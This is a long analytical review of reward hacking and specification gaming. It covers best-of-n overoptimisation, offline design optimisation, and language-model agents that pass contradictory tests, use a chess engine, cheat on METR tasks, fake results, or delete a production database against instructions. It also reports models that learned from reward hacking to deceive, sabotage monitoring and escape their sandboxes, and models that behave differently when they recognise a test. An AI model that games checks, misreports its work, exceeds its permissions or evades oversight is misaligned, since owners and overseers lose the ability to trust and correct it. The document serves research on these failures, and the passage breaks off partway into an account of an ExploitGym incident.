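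*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies best-of-n and similar methods, which choose among a trained model's answers without retraining it. This resembles a person asking for many plans and carrying out the one that scores best.

According to one theorem, as n increases, the true reward can only keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If the curve had at most one turning point, a developer who found a peak would know that there wasn't another.

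The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose that the only good answers are those whose proxy scores fall between the 80th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%. The chance that best-of-n selects a good answer is 10% with one candidate, rises to 26% with five, falls to 1% with 50 and rises again to 63% with 10,000. The theorem holds for best-of-n if the average true reward rises once and then falls as the proxy score increases, which may be a reasonable description of many proxies.

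In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They made the proxy exact for most answers but reversed its relationship to the true reward among the highest-scoring ones. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, choosing less greedily gave a 10% better true reward when there were about 50 or more candidates, because the highest-scoring of 50 candidates comes from that group 92% of the time.

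Their second experiment followed Gao and colleagues' design, with small proxies trained on a larger model's preferences. Optimising for some of these proxies increased the true reward up to a point and then reduced it. For others, it reduced the true reward from the start, so the best policy was not to optimise at all.

Their remedy, HedgeTune, looks for the point at which further optimisation stops improving the true reward. One version applies it to "soft" best-of-n, which usually picks a high-scoring candidate but sometimes picks another. This avoided the decline in their experiments, but it requires a set of answers with known true rewards.

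### Designing from old data

The closest laboratory equivalent of a one-shot objective is offline model-based optimisation. A system receives a fixed record of past designs, such as proteins, materials or robot bodies, and a measurement of how well each one worked, then must propose new designs without testing any of them. Such a method would be useful when each test means synthesising a molecule or building an aircraft.

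An obvious way to find a good design is to train a neural network to predict a design's performance and then search for the design with the highest prediction. The search usually uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly makes the small change that raises the prediction fastest. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) explains why this often fails. The network is accurate only near the designs in its training data, and some of its predictions elsewhere are much too high. Gradient ascent moves towards high predictions even when they are wrong, so it tends to leave the region where the network is accurate. The resulting design may not even be valid.

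Keeping every new design close to the old ones prevents this but also limits improvement. A better design usually has to differ somewhat from anything in the record. A system can often find one by combining good parts from separate past designs. If one past robot had the best legs and another the best body, and legs and body contribute independently to performance, a system can combine them without having seen the combination.

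Conservative objective models change the training of the predictor instead of restricting the search. During training, the method starts from past designs and runs gradient ascent on the current predictor for 50 steps, to find the designs that a search would be likely to propose. It then lowers the predictions for those designs and raises the predictions for the recorded ones. The predictor f minimises

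½ × E_data[(f(x) − y)²] + α × (E_search[f(x)] − E_data[f(x)]),

where y is the measured performance of design x, and the two kinds of average are over recorded designs and designs found by the search.

A simplified case shows what the second term does. If the predictor could set each design's score separately, and the search always reached the same designs, the minimum would be at

f(x) = y − α × (s/p − 1),

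where s is how often the search reaches the design and p is how often it appears in the data. With α = 0.5, a design that the search reaches three times as often as it appears in the data loses 1 point. A design that the search reaches half as often gains 0.25. The penalty therefore falls on whatever the optimiser favours but the record does not support.

If α is too small, the search can still exploit errors in the predictions, and if it is too large, the search never leaves the recorded designs. Without new tests, researchers cannot find the right value directly. Trabucco and colleagues instead limit how far the average prediction for searched designs can exceed the average for recorded ones, using one limit for all continuous designs and another for all discrete ones. The final search starts at the best recorded design and takes the same 50 steps as in training, so that it stays in the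 region where training lowered the predictions.

The method gave the best results on four of seven tasks and beat the best earlier method by a factor of 1.16 overall. The researchers also prove, under several assumptions, that it does not overestimate designs near the recorded ones, but the proof does not cover designs further away. Liu and colleagues have since applied a similar pessimism to reinforcement learning, where it improved worst-case results in five environments.

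*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) provides eight tasks for comparing methods fairly. One task is to find the chemical formula of a superconductor that works at a high temperature, given 21,263 known materials. Another is to design the body of a four-legged robot that runs as fast as possible, given 25,009 earlier bodies. On many of the tasks, existing methods found designs better than any in the data, so a system can sometimes improve on past results without feedback.

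Simple methods, even naive gradient ascent, did comparatively well on these tasks. This weakens the claim that optimising against a learned score will usually fail, but the explanation of how it fails could still be right, because a short search from a good starting point may stop before the score's errors become serious.

Researchers also score such tasks in a way that makes them easier than a real one-shot decision. According to Trabucco and colleagues, producing a single optimal design from old data alone is very difficult, so researchers usually let a method propose many designs and report the performance at some percentile of the batch. Suppose a method proposes 100 designs and each independently has a 3% chance of being excellent. The batch will contain at least one excellent design about 95% of the time, so a score based on the best design will usually look impressive. But someone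 who can build only one design, and can't tell which are excellent, will succeed 3% of the time.

*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) approaches the problem through ranking, which suits decisions where only the top-ranked design gets built.

### A cleaning robot with a built-in loophole

Experiments of this kind usually have to estimate the gap between proxy and goal. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a world small enough to calculate it exactly. A simulated robot has 40 steps to clean a five-by-five grid containing four patches of dirt and a bin. It can carry patches to the bin one at a time or cover a patch with a rug. The proxy is a sensor that counts the squares without visible dirt, up to 24. The true reward counts only the dirt that reaches the bin.

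Osei trained one agent on the sensor alone and another with a penalty for covering dirt or for still carrying it at the end.

| Final run | Sensor only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor score (maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Patches delivered to the bin (maximum 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Patches covered with a rug | 2 | 0 |

The sensor didn't distinguish between the two agents, although one had delivered half the dirt and the other none, so their proxy scores gave no reason to choose the better one.

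Osei proves that, in this world, the increase in the sensor's count equals the number of patches delivered plus the number of penalties. A rule that allowed at most K penalties would therefore guarantee that the true reward is no more than K below that increase. This guarantee is much stronger than an average improvement, but the experiment instead used a fixed penalty, which discourages the penalised behaviour without capping it.

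The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The second agent also learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which supplied half of each training batch, and it trained for 800 episodes instead of 500. Its final run still earned one penalty because it ended with a patch picked up but not delivered. The published figures for the first agent also don't quite agree. A sensor score of 23 means three dirty squares changed, but the calculation counts two.

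The guarantee depends on knowing every way to fool the sensor. Osei could list them all because the robot had only six possible actions. If the robot could also unplug the sensor, the sum would no longer hold, and a cap on the listed penalties would guarantee nothing about that trick.

### Where the true score comes from

Each of these experiments relies on a source of correct answers that can itself be wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold model only stands in for what people want, and that their results do not capture any difference between the two. Human judges can also be wrong, because they may prefer an answer that only appears to give them what they want.

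Some of the Design-Bench tasks have the same problem. A second learned model scored the proposed superconductors, which nobody synthesised. Its rankings of materials it was not trained on had a correlation of 0.92 with real measurements. This model had more data than the systems it evaluated, but both models could still wrongly give a sufficiently unusual material a high score, and it would count as a success. Trabucco and colleagues accept this loss of realism because physical tests would make the benchmark impractical. The robot tasks use a physics simulator instead of a learned model. The simulator defines success exactly within the simulation but may not match a real robot.

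Knowing the true score also lets researchers find the peak after they have passed it. Aouad and colleagues chose the best number of candidates by looking at the gold scores, and HedgeTune calculates it from a sample of them. Someone who gets only one attempt can't measure the true score for that attempt in advance. They can calibrate the search on earlier tasks with known results, but this helps only if the proxy fails at about the same point in the new task. A city that tested average speed with Pan and colleagues' smaller driving agents would have seen cars merging as intended, with no warning that a larger agent would leave them on the ramp.

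## Experiments with language-model agents given a goal

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a code editor, and take many steps towards a goal. Barnett is optimistic about specification because language models can infer what people mean. Several groups have since tested whether agents do what people mean when an unintended method would score better.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, told language models to beat a strong chess engine. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they act, often tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine.

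In June of that year METR, which measures what AI models can do, reported that leading models were exploiting flaws in how its tasks were scored. The models could identify this as behaviour the task setters would not want. METR also tried adding instructions. Joseph Rogero of MIRI reproduces the results in a later overview, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026).

| Instruction added to the task | Attempts with reward hacking |
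|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the result will support Alzheimer's research | 70% |

Rogero's table doesn't give the number of attempts, so the differences between the rows may be due to chance. But no instruction brought the rate below 70%, and ambiguity is a poor explanation for that. An instruction can leave it unclear which methods the designer had in mind, but "do not cheat" fairly clearly rules out exploiting a scoring flaw.

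### Tasks that no honest method can complete

An agent can get a high score by solving a task or by gaming it, so somebody normally has to inspect the work to tell which happened. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by using tasks that nobody could complete honestly. The researchers took programming tasks with a written specification and automatic tests, and altered the tests to contradict the specification. In the "one-off" version, one test required a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests required different answers to the same question. Agents were told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so an agent that passed had almost certainly broken its instructions.

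ImpossibleBench gives coding agents tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by violating the instructions. It includes two versions of 103 short programming problems and 349 repairs to real software. The one-off version changes one test to expect a wrong result, and the conflicting version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off programming problems, but it passed 76% of the one-off repairs and 54% of the conflicting repairs.

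These rates depended on the instructions and on the other actions available to the agent. The stricter instructions told agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. In a separate experiment, agents could also end the task by asking a person to step in.

| Change | Model | Conflicting tasks | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | Short problems | 92% | 1% |
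| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | Repairs | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | Repairs | 55% | 50% |
| Option to call for a person | GPT-5 | Repairs | 54% | 9% |
| Option to call for a person | OpenAI o3 | Repairs | 49% | 12% |

Stricter wording almost eliminated gaming on the short problems but reduced it only modestly on the repairs. Someone who tested the wording on short problems and then relied on it for a single important repair would have trusted it far too much. The option to call for a person reduced gaming much more in OpenAI's models than in Claude Opus 4.1.

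Agents could normally submit up to ten times and see which tests they had failed. This raised the average gaming rate on conflicting repairs across all models from 33% to 38%. Repeated failure may push an agent towards gaming, so an agent with only one submission may be slightly less likely to do so.

An agent can score on these tasks only by breaking its instructions, so the rates don't show how often agents game ordinary work. But people sometimes set impossible tasks without knowing it. Suppose 10% of a company's tasks are impossible, and an agent honestly completes 80% of the rest. If it games 54% of the impossible ones, about 7% of its apparent successes are false. At a gaming rate of 9%, the figure is about 1%. Whether 7% is tolerable depends on whether anyone takes an irreversible step based on one apparent success.

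The false successes can be hard to detect. Zhong and colleagues used other language models to check the agents' records for cheating. These monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42–65% on the repair tasks. In one case, an agent claimed that the wrong behaviour kept the software compatible with older versions, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave seven of the conflicting repairs to three newer models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). In some runs, Zhang told the agent that another agent had changed the forbidden tests, and whether that agent had got away with it. In others, the agent received a message falsely claiming that a person in charge had authorised the change.

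Across all of Zhang's set-ups, no agent changed the tests in the 150 runs without the false message. Agents changed them in 3 of the 52 runs with the message, and in one of those the agent then undid the change. The other two were among seven runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol had a full set of programming tools. It changed no tests in seven runs with a more restricted set, but that difference is too small to show that the tools mattered.

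These results don't show that newer models have stopped gaming impossible tasks. Zhang told every agent at the start that the tests were contradictory, whereas Zhong and colleagues' agents had to discover this. The 150 runs also repeat the same seven tasks, so they provide less evidence than 150 separate tasks would. An agent that believes a false permission has arguably been deceived, which is different from gaming an objective.

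The wording of the instructions affected whether Fable 5.1 reported the contradiction to a person. Under Zhang's own instructions, it did so in all 13 runs that included no message about peers or permission. Under instructions adapted from ImpossibleBench, which told it to stop if the tests were flawed, it did so in none of seven runs. It didn't change the tests under either set of instructions, but an owner can't learn from a silent stop that the objective needs correcting.

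### Whether the words or the model are at fault

After repeating a chess experiment by Dean Valentine, Hoang (2026) argues in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* that if a small change in wording stops an agent from gaming a task, the original wording may simply have been unclear. Valentine's post had reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable "still hack" in simple tests of this kind. Hoang had the means to repeat only the test on Astra.

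According to its instructions, Astra was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess" against a leading chess program, and only a win would score. A chess engine was available on the computer. Astra used it in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short definition that described it as working things out through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition didn't forbid using the engine. Astra read it at the start of each of five games, never used the engine, and lost all five.

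Five games are too few to establish a rate. An agent that used the engine 45% of the time would have about a 5% chance of not using it in any of the five games. But chance can't plausibly explain the whole drop from 20 out of 20.

Hoang next looked for the shortest effective wording, testing 41 versions in three games each and the five most promising in another ten. The extra games were needed because the best of 41 wordings after three games might just have been lucky (the optimiser's curse again). Three of the five wordings led to no engine use in the new games. Of the other two, replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" led to engine use in one game out of ten, and a definition consisting of "Your own knowledge" led to engine use in three.

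Hoang concludes that Valentine's interpretation, in which Astra knowingly broke a rule, is weaker than it seemed, because a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. Hoang still thinks the original test has some validity, because a test of chess ability implies that the player chooses the moves.

The replication shows that Astra was not determined to win by any means, since it accepted near-certain defeat once the wording changed. This doesn't establish that Astra had misunderstood the original instructions, because a model that knew what the tester wanted but treated anything not excluded as allowed would have behaved the same way. Astra's silence about the engine is consistent with both explanations. A better test would ask Astra before the game whether the tester would want it to use an engine. METR's 2025 results also suggest that clearer instructions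 don't always help, because models kept exploiting the scoring after METR told them not to cheat.

A commenter, Brendan Long, replied that a genie is extremely dangerous if it needs such precise wording. An experimenter can try every phrasing to see which one works, but a person with a practical task has to know beforehand which one will work. This reply is strong when there is only one attempt at the objective, whether the fault lies in the wording or in the model. Hoang played 123 games to choose five wordings, and one of the five still led to engine use in three of the next ten games that used it.

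### When gaming spoils the measurement

Someone who can't rehearse a task may have to rely on an agent's record on other tasks. METR (June 2026) found that gaming had made GPT-5.6 Sol's record almost impossible to interpret.

METR was estimating Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

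| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of Sol's abilities.

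None of the three treatments is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. The strict rule is the most relevant for someone deciding whether to trust Sol with one irreversible job, because they would want to know how often it does what they mean.

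The measurement is also some evidence against the objection that researchers find gaming because they set impossible tasks. METR built its suite to measure ability, and Sol still looked for ways around the tasks. METR cautions that the wording of the tasks and of the agent's general instructions can affect cheating rates.

METR published these results under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve the post. METR says it understood the review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions as a result. OpenAI could still have legally blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

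It's not clear that gaming becomes more common as models improve. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally gamed more, but newer Claude models did so less than an older one. Rogero reports similarly mixed results from other tests, and found that the exploits have become more sophisticated.

### Searching simulated regulations for loopholes

Regulations, like objectives, use written conditions to stand in for a purpose. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model trained to score well under a set of rules would find ways to defeat the rules' purpose. They built 72 simulated settings. For 32 of these, they used real regulations with loopholes that authorities later closed or moved to close, and removed the amendments.

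In each round, the model read the rules and scoring criteria and wrote a set of strategies. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. A second language model predicted each strategy's outcome and scored it, and the researchers used the scores to train the first model by reinforcement learning. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the researchers' system added a rule against it and continued.

Across the 32 historical settings, the trained model's strategies matched an average of 61.25% of the amendments. In one about airline tickets, for example, the score rewarded a traveller for arriving as cheaply as possible, and one strategy matched nine of the ten restrictions on the researchers' list.

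Liu, Mou and colleagues emphasise the role of training, but best-of-n without training matched 53.75% of the amendments using the same number of strategies. Across 20 settings rewritten as fictional worlds, best-of-n outperformed training, 60.6% to 52.1%. Much of the danger may therefore come from asking an ordinary model for many plans and choosing the one that scores highest.

The model kept finding loopholes as rules were added, even when the researchers continued for 100 rounds instead of 10 in five settings. Later strategies often followed the wording of a new rule but kept the trick it was meant to prevent. The patches to the wish in Yudkowsky's burning-building story have the same weakness. When the researchers asked the model to criticise its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes.

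The model may have remembered some of the historical loopholes from its training data, since they are public knowledge. The fictional settings reduce this problem, but the researchers planted loopholes in them for the model to find. A language model also judged whether each strategy matched an amendment. It agreed with human judgements on 93 of 100 sample pairs, but the researchers acknowledge that it may give too much credit to broad strategies. They present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as an estimate of real damage.

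The study also involves two sets of intentions, the traveller's and those of the people who wrote the airline's rules. A traveller who asks for the cheapest trip and gets it has no complaint about the objective, but the rule-writers' intentions are not met. This still matters for one-shot objectives, because a person who writes constraints on an irreversible action is in the rule-writers' position. The results suggest that a system searching for a high score may satisfy the constraints as literally as it satisfies the objective.

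### Spread from reward hacking to other behaviour

A model rewarded for exploiting a flaw may learn only that exploit, or it may learn something more general about pursuing scores.

According to Rogero's summary of a 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that learning to reward hack drastically increased a model's other unwanted behaviour, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human preferences removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only in conversation would have missed the remaining problem.

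The spread was smaller when the developers told the model during training that exploits were acceptable. This may be because the model otherwise learns to disobey as well as to exploit, but Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why the method works.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to game programming tests scored higher on measures of deception and sabotage of oversight as training went on, while a comparison model's scores fell. This makes it less likely that reinforcement learning would have produced the rise even if the model had not learned to game the tests.

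Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a larger experiment. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which models had gamed the reward or could have. In later simulations, the model tried to break out of its restricted computer environment and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training did not go as far, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

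The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the training caused the change. It is weaker evidence about the effects of ordinary training, because all 80 environments were exploitable. When Anthropic reviewed its normal mix of training environments in the spring of 2026, it flagged just over 10% of them, and some of those had other faults, such as broken tasks. Anthropic also says that cheating in training is not the only cause of misaligned behaviour.

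This kind of spread links outer alignment to inner alignment. A flawed reward in training is an outer alignment failure, but the model can carry the habits it learned into tasks whose objectives don't have that flaw. Even a well-written one-shot objective could lead to a bad result if the system had learned to chase scores on other tasks.

### Whether models behave differently in tests

The experiments could understate the danger if a model recognises a test and behaves better than it would in real use, or overstate it if the model treats an exploit as a harmless move in a game. There is some evidence for this concern, because METR observed Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

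Several Claude models gained access to real computer systems during security tests in which they had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic then tested models in a simulated version of one incident. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so their rate in a real setting could be lower.

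Mythos 5's statements were a less reliable guide. Anthropic replayed parts of the original incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue. A model's belief that "this is only a test" gives little protection if the model can keep believing it while taking a real, irreversible action.

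Agents also game specifications outside tests. According to Rogero, the research organisation Transluce examined records of people using coding agents for real work and found high rates of agents overstating their success or weakening checks on their work. It classed nearly 2% of the records as severe. These findings don't come from a controlled comparison, but they are hard to attribute to artificial tasks.

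METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. If future models misbehaved much less in tests, METR says it could become more worried, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that telling whether a model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

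## Recorded cases, from simulations to live systems

Many experiments on language-model agents use tasks that tempt the agent to cheat. Researchers and users have also recorded gaming that nobody was looking for. These cases show that gaming happens in ordinary work, although they are much weaker evidence about how often it does.

The oldest collections come mostly from simulations. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues gathered stories from researchers who evolve programs and robots by copying them, making random changes and keeping the ones that score best. By April 2020, DeepMind's list of specification gaming had about 60 examples, which Krakovna and colleagues took from earlier lists and other researchers. Dharna and colleagues extend Lehman's collection to other kinds of machine learning, mostly with new accounts from the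 scientists involved.

### Flawed scores

In the best-known case, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which most people would try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around it. The researchers used these points as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a finished race.

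The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

The trick depended on the course as well as the scoring rule. Dharna and colleagues think the agent probably wouldn't have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out differently or there had been no lagoon. Someone who read only the scoring rule could easily have approved it.

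Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s, searched for useful rules of thumb and gave each one a numerical worth. A rule gained worth by helping to make valuable discoveries. One rule that the program had created soon rose almost to the maximum. Lenat at first couldn't see what made it so good, but then found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery.

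The rule could earn credit without contributing anything because it could edit the record that determined its worth. Krakovna and colleagues warn that designers often assume a system's actions can't affect its task specification. But every real-world specification is stored somewhere, such as on a computer or in a person's head, where a system may be able to change it.

Using a person's judgement as the score has a similar weakness. In a 2017 experiment, people compared video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the clip in which the hand came closer to grasping an object. They saw the scene from only one angle, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to hold the object. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding visual cues to make depth easier to judge.

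### Flawed environments

Even when a score describes the right result, the system's environment can offer an unintended way to reach it. Researchers trained agents to command small armies in the computer game StarCraft II, and the agents' rewards rose as expected. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents were moving their armies out of the area where they had control. This handed the armies to the game's built-in program, which fought fairly well.

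The researchers closed this loophole by changing how the boundary worked. Dharna and colleagues say the case would have counted as a flawed reward if the researchers had instead penalised agents for leaving the area. The classification therefore depends partly on which fix the researchers chose.

An agent can also exploit errors in a learned model of its environment. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play the game Doom entirely inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The agent discovered ways of moving that stopped the imitated monsters from shooting and could make fireballs disappear as they formed. These movements have no such effect in the real game. A plan chosen because it does well in a simulator could fail in the same way, and if the plan is irreversible, there would be no second attempt.

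Physical tests also have loopholes. Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. They deliberately left out capacitors, the components that normally set the frequency. The score rewarded any measurable output, closeness to the target frequency, and steadiness over a 2-millisecond sample, which is only 50 cycles at that frequency.

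One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The search had built a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, and those signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to score well. The circuit would presumably have stopped working in a room without computers. Dharna and colleagues classify this as a flawed environment, but the scoring was also flawed, because it rewarded amplified noise and sampled the signal too briefly.

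Lehman and colleagues' collection includes a case in which a test led simulated organisms to evolve deceptive behavior. Charles Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His program tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent, yet copying rates kept rising. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received inputs that appeared only in the test environment. They didn't need to understand the test to do this, because the program deleted mutants that copied quickly during the test and left the ones that copied quickly only outside it.

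Krakovna and colleagues argue that bugs in a simulator are relevant to the real world, even if they may not seem so, because the underlying fault is a designer's wrong assumption. The designer of a traffic-control system, for example, might wrongly assume that the road network's software has no security flaws. Bird and Layzell's radio supports this argument because it exploited a feature of a real laboratory that nobody had thought to mention.

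### What exposed the loopholes

People found these exploits by looking beyond the score. OpenAI saw the boat circling, Lenat read the rule, and Bird and Layzell connected an oscilloscope. Records of play exposed a similar exploit in NetHack, a dungeon exploration game. An agent was scored as reaching a character called the Oracle in 40% of its attempts, an unprecedented result on a very hard task, but it had never left the first level. It was eating a hallucinogenic mould, which made monsters' appearance change at random, and the scoring program counted a success whenever a monster beside the agent looked like the Oracle.

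Earlier methods had not found this trick. The researchers suspected that their method found it because it explored more effectively, using rewards based on a language model's assessments of progress. Pan and colleagues' larger driving agents likewise exploited a flaw that smaller ones did not.

Repairs also tend to take several rounds. When OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to carry a wall away across an endless plain. The researchers enclosed the space, but the seekers later learned to ride on top of boxes over the hiders' defences, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the enclosing walls. The researchers found each exploit only because they could run the game again after fixing the last one.

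### How many actions in real use are irreversible

Language-model agents now work on real computer systems, and some of their actions can't be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public API. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. Anthropic's model Claude then classified each call.

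Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval.

Judging by these figures, most agent work appears not to be one-shot. But 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions, and an agent may make many calls in one job. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 calls would include at least one irreversible call about 55% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because irreversible calls are likely to be concentrated in certain kinds of job. Many irreversible calls are also minor, such as Anthropic's example of an email to a customer.

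Anthropic could analyse each call only in isolation, which could hide some irreversible outcomes. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup, and deleting the backup is reversible if the file still exists. A call-by-call analysis might classify both deletions as reversible, although together they destroy the data.

The figure for human involvement is an upper bound. When Anthropic checked Claude's work by hand, Claude had sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, for example because an agent was processing text that a person had written. However, some customers may review the results in ways that Anthropic can't see. The company also couldn't separate real actions from tests, and the sample covers only its own models between late 2025 and early 2026. Jobs with many steps, such as programming, count for more because they involve more calls.

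Multiplying 0.8% by the remaining 27% would not give the rate at which agents act irreversibly without a person involved. Some companies may require approval for exactly those actions, which would make the combination rarer than the product. It could also be more common, because people appeared to be less involved in complex tasks (67% of calls, compared with 87% on the simplest tasks).

New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns instead of 5%. Interrupting works well when a person can correct a programming mistake a minute later, but it doesn't help if an irreversible call has already finished.

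### What users report

Anthropic's figures describe actions but don't show which ones went wrong. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving AI agents. A language model sorted them into categories and rated the harm.

| Rating | Meaning | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
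| Minor | Recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Significant | Real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Severe | Irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |
| Unrated | Rating missing or unreadable | 27 | 0.7% |

The compilers state that these reports are unverified. They searched GitHub (a site where programmers share code and report faults), Hacker News, LessWrong and X, though the published figures leave out posts from X. Many people who post on these sites are programmers or already interested in AI safety. The published figures include only reports that the classifier labelled with at least 90% confidence, but that confidence doesn't measure whether the user described the event accurately.

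The "severe" category also includes both irreversible harm and critical harm, which people may be able to repair. So even if all 121 reports are true, they are not a count of irreversible failures.

### Gaming, error and exceeding permission

Most of these complaints describe plain errors, where the agent fails even at the objective as written, rather than specification gaming. A better-written objective might prevent specification gaming, but an agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misread a name needs to be more competent.

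An agent exceeds its permission when it does something it had no authority to do, even if the result is what the person wanted. For example, an agent might publish a correct repair to a website after the site's owner told it to wait. The owner could prevent this by withholding the password, but not by rewriting the agent's goal.

The classifier could give a report several labels. It applied "reward hacking" to only 217 of the collection's 3,607 reports, or 6%. Adding every report labelled as faking a measurement or tampering with tests brings the total to at most 349, still under 10%. The classifier applied "overeagerness" to 1,566 reports and "destructive actions" to 622.

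The compilers use a broader definition. In their accompanying essay, also called *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, they describe the whole collection as reward hacking. They argue that training rewards agents more for finishing tasks than for respecting limits, so an agent that overrides a safeguard is still pursuing reward. They may be right in many cases, but a complaint on a website can't establish what training taught an agent. The compilers also urge AI companies to act, and the broader definition makes their case look stronger.

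### A deleted production database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. According to his public posts, it still ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had deleted the data and that he could not restore an earlier version. He tried anyway, and the restore succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

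The deletion shows no sign of specification gaming, because an empty database didn't satisfy anything Lemkin had asked for. The agent exceeded its permission and probably also misjudged the state of the database. Its later explanations are poor evidence of the cause, since a language model can give a plausible but false account of its actions. Lemkin also reported that the agent invented user records and falsely claimed that tests had passed. Those actions are closer to gaming, because they make unfinished work look finished.

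The agent also wrongly believed that the deletion could not be undone, though this mistake only caused alarm. It would be much worse for an agent to delete something because it wrongly believed there was a backup. People deciding whether an action is reversible should check the backup themselves.

### The Hugging Face incident

A year later, a much larger incident began when OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. To succeed, an agent had to exploit a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have and intended to isolate them from the internet and from one another.

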